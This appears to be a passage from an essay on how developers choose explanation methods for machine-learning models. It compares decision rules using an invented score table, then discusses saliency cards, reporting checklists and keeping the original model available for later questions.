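A more careful developer could start by rejecting every method that fails a necessary test. Sarpong and Commey regard the randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient. This strategy assumes that every later use needs the tested property and that the test measures it. Not every use needs robustness, because some users seeking recourse need scores that change abruptly. The original randomisation check arguably doesn't measure the property it is meant to test, since noise improves a method's result.

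Few properties matter to everyone. Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people about ten properties, and eight of the properties were unimportant to at least one person. Six people called sensitivity to changes in the model essential, more than for any other property, but the computational biologist called it unimportant. The biologist would presumably still reject a method that ignored the model completely, so a very lenient sensitivity test is safe to apply before the task is known, though it eliminates few methods.

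Practical limits can rule out more methods. The biologist can use some models only through a web page, which excludes any method that needs gradients. A developer can know about this restriction before knowing the task.

### Three rules for choosing one method

Suppose several methods remain, and the developer can list the likely tasks and measure how useful each method is for them. The numbers below are invented for illustration and use a scale from 0 to 100. Regret is the gap between a method's score on a task and the best score on that task. The best value in each of the last three columns is in bold.

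| Method | Recourse | Auditing | Data errors | Average | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 70 | 30 | **65** | 30 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** | 45 |
| C | 65 | 45 | 70 | 60 | 45 | **30** |

Method A has the best average result, B has the best worst-case result, and C has the smallest maximum regret. So even a developer who knows exactly how well each method works would choose a different one under each of these three sensible rules.

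The average also depends on how likely each task is, and the table treats them as equally likely. If half of all users were looking for data errors, with the rest divided evenly between recourse and auditing, A would average 56 and C 63. C has the higher average once data errors account for more than about 41% of use.

Expected Gradients ranks first overall in LATEC, and Gradient × Input ranks first overall in Duan and colleagues' benchmark, but both results are averages over automatic tests, not tasks. A developer who relies on them assumes that the mix of tests resembles the mix of future uses. Average ranks also don't show how badly a method fails. If A scored 0 on data errors instead of 30, its average rank would still be the best of the three, although its average score would drop to 55, below C's.

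Choosing by the worst result makes sense when any failure would do serious harm, but it can be needlessly cautious. B would not have the best average no matter how common each task was, because a user who tossed a coin between A and C would do at least as well on average in every task. The rule also works poorly if the list includes a task on which every method fails, like the foxes in Colin and colleagues' study, because tiny differences on that task then determine the choice.

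Regret depends on which other methods are under consideration. Suppose we add a fourth method that scores 20, 95 and 20. It has the lowest average and the lowest worst score, but it raises the best score for auditing from 70 to 95. This increases C's maximum regret to 50, and A now has the smallest maximum regret.

With real results, the three rules sometimes lead to the same choice. In the experiment where LIME helped people more with furniture prices and SHAP helped them more with missing ages, LIME is the better choice under all three, although SHAP would have the better average if more than about 60% of users were looking for data errors. There are no such results for most methods and tasks.

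Without assigning weights, the developer can drop any method that another method equals or beats on every task and clearly beats on at least one. This is called Pareto selection. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026), which concerns AI on very small chips, bases its selection procedure on it. Pareto selection eliminates none of the methods in the table above.

### Supplying several methods

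If the developer supplies both A and C, users who always pick the better one for their task get 95, 70 and 70, an average of 78. Users who always pick the worse one get 65, 45 and 30, an average of 47. Supplying both therefore beats supplying A alone only if users choose correctly more than about 58% of the time.

Users given several explanations may not choose the one that suits their task, given how strongly people in Krishna and colleagues' study favoured KernelSHAP. Labelling each explanation with the question it answers would probably help. It would also help to supply methods that differ in what they compute. A user who sees the gradient and SmoothGrad agree may take this as confirmation, but the two methods are closely related and may share the same error.

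Users can avoid choosing a method by averaging the methods' scores, but the average may not answer any user's question. A similar problem arises when an ensemble of retrained models gives two features equal scores even though no single model relies on them equally.

### Cards and checklists

Another strategy is to document each method and leave the choice to someone who knows the task. Boggust and colleagues designed saliency cards for this purpose. A card describes one method under ten headings in three groups:

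| Group | What the card records |
|---|---|
| How the method works | Whether it gives the same map every time, how much depends on its settings, what access to the model it needs, how long it takes, and how easily a user can understand what the scores mean |
| Sensitivity | Whether the map responds properly to changes in the input, in the class to be explained and in the model |
| Perception | Whether the map avoids highlighting unnecessary features, and whether what people see in it matches the scores |

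The entries on sensitivity and perception summarise published tests. Interviewees who had previously chosen methods by popularity now began with what their work required, and could compare methods on those points within minutes. One researcher, who computes maps for entire datasets, considered speed essential. On one graphics processor, the gradient takes roughly a hundredth of a second per photograph and LIME roughly ten seconds. For 100,000 photographs, the gradient would take about 17 minutes and LIME about 12 days.

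The interviews show that the cards changed how people chose a method, but nobody tested the chosen methods on the interviewees' tasks, so we don't know whether they chose better. The interviewees also already knew what they wanted the maps for. Users can't always compare Integrated Gradients with Grad-CAM from the cards, because researchers have tested Integrated Gradients far more for input sensitivity. A card lets a developer postpone the choice, which helps only if someone better informed makes it later.

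Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that users think in questions and can't reliably translate a question into the name of a technique. They propose that a language model should read the question, ask about the user's goal if necessary, and select the technique. They sketch such a system for medical images but haven't tested it with users, and they acknowledge that researchers still need to measure how unreliable users' own choices are. The language model could also choose badly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) takes the simpler approach of giving written guidance. The guidance starts from the question, the type of model and the setting, and doesn't present any method as best overall.

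The checklist that Sarpong and Commey proposed in July 2026 is for authors who report attributions. It has ten items:

- The first three cover the model and the exact output explained, the features and how the authors processed the scores for display, and the reference input.
- Items four to seven cover how the method represents absent features, its path or sampling scheme, the axioms it satisfies, and its approximation error and random seeds.
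- The last three ask for at least one randomisation check, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known ways in which the method can fail in that setting.

These details would let a reader see whether two methods really disagree. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and represent absent features in the same way, and then ruling out approximation error.

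None of the ten items covers the purpose of the explanation. One of the worked examples is a SHAP analysis of a credit model, with a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated. An applicant who read it would learn how the analyst computed the scores, but not whether a higher income would help her. Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a shorter checklist that includes the intended use, the people involved, and a test with users in that setting. The developer of a general method could satisfy it only by picking one use, and would then have evidence only for that use.

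### Keeping the model available

Much of the pressure to choose a method early comes from assuming that the later user will have only the explanation and not the model. If she, or someone acting for her, can still run the model, she can state her question first and then choose a method or query the model directly.

For this to work, the organisation has to keep the exact model, the original input, the software that prepared it and any reference data. Another model that makes the same predictions isn't an adequate replacement. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that such models can give different attributions, especially when they are of different types, such as a tree-based model and a linear one. If a bank has switched models since refusing an applicant, it could give her reasons based on the new model that may not apply to the original decision.

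Keeping the model so it can be explained later doesn't help a developer who has no question yet. It also doesn't work when an explanation has to accompany the decision, such as a lender's refusal of a loan. But the lender already knows one use for the explanation, so it can choose a method that identifies the reasons for the model's decision, and keep the model to answer applicants' other questions later.
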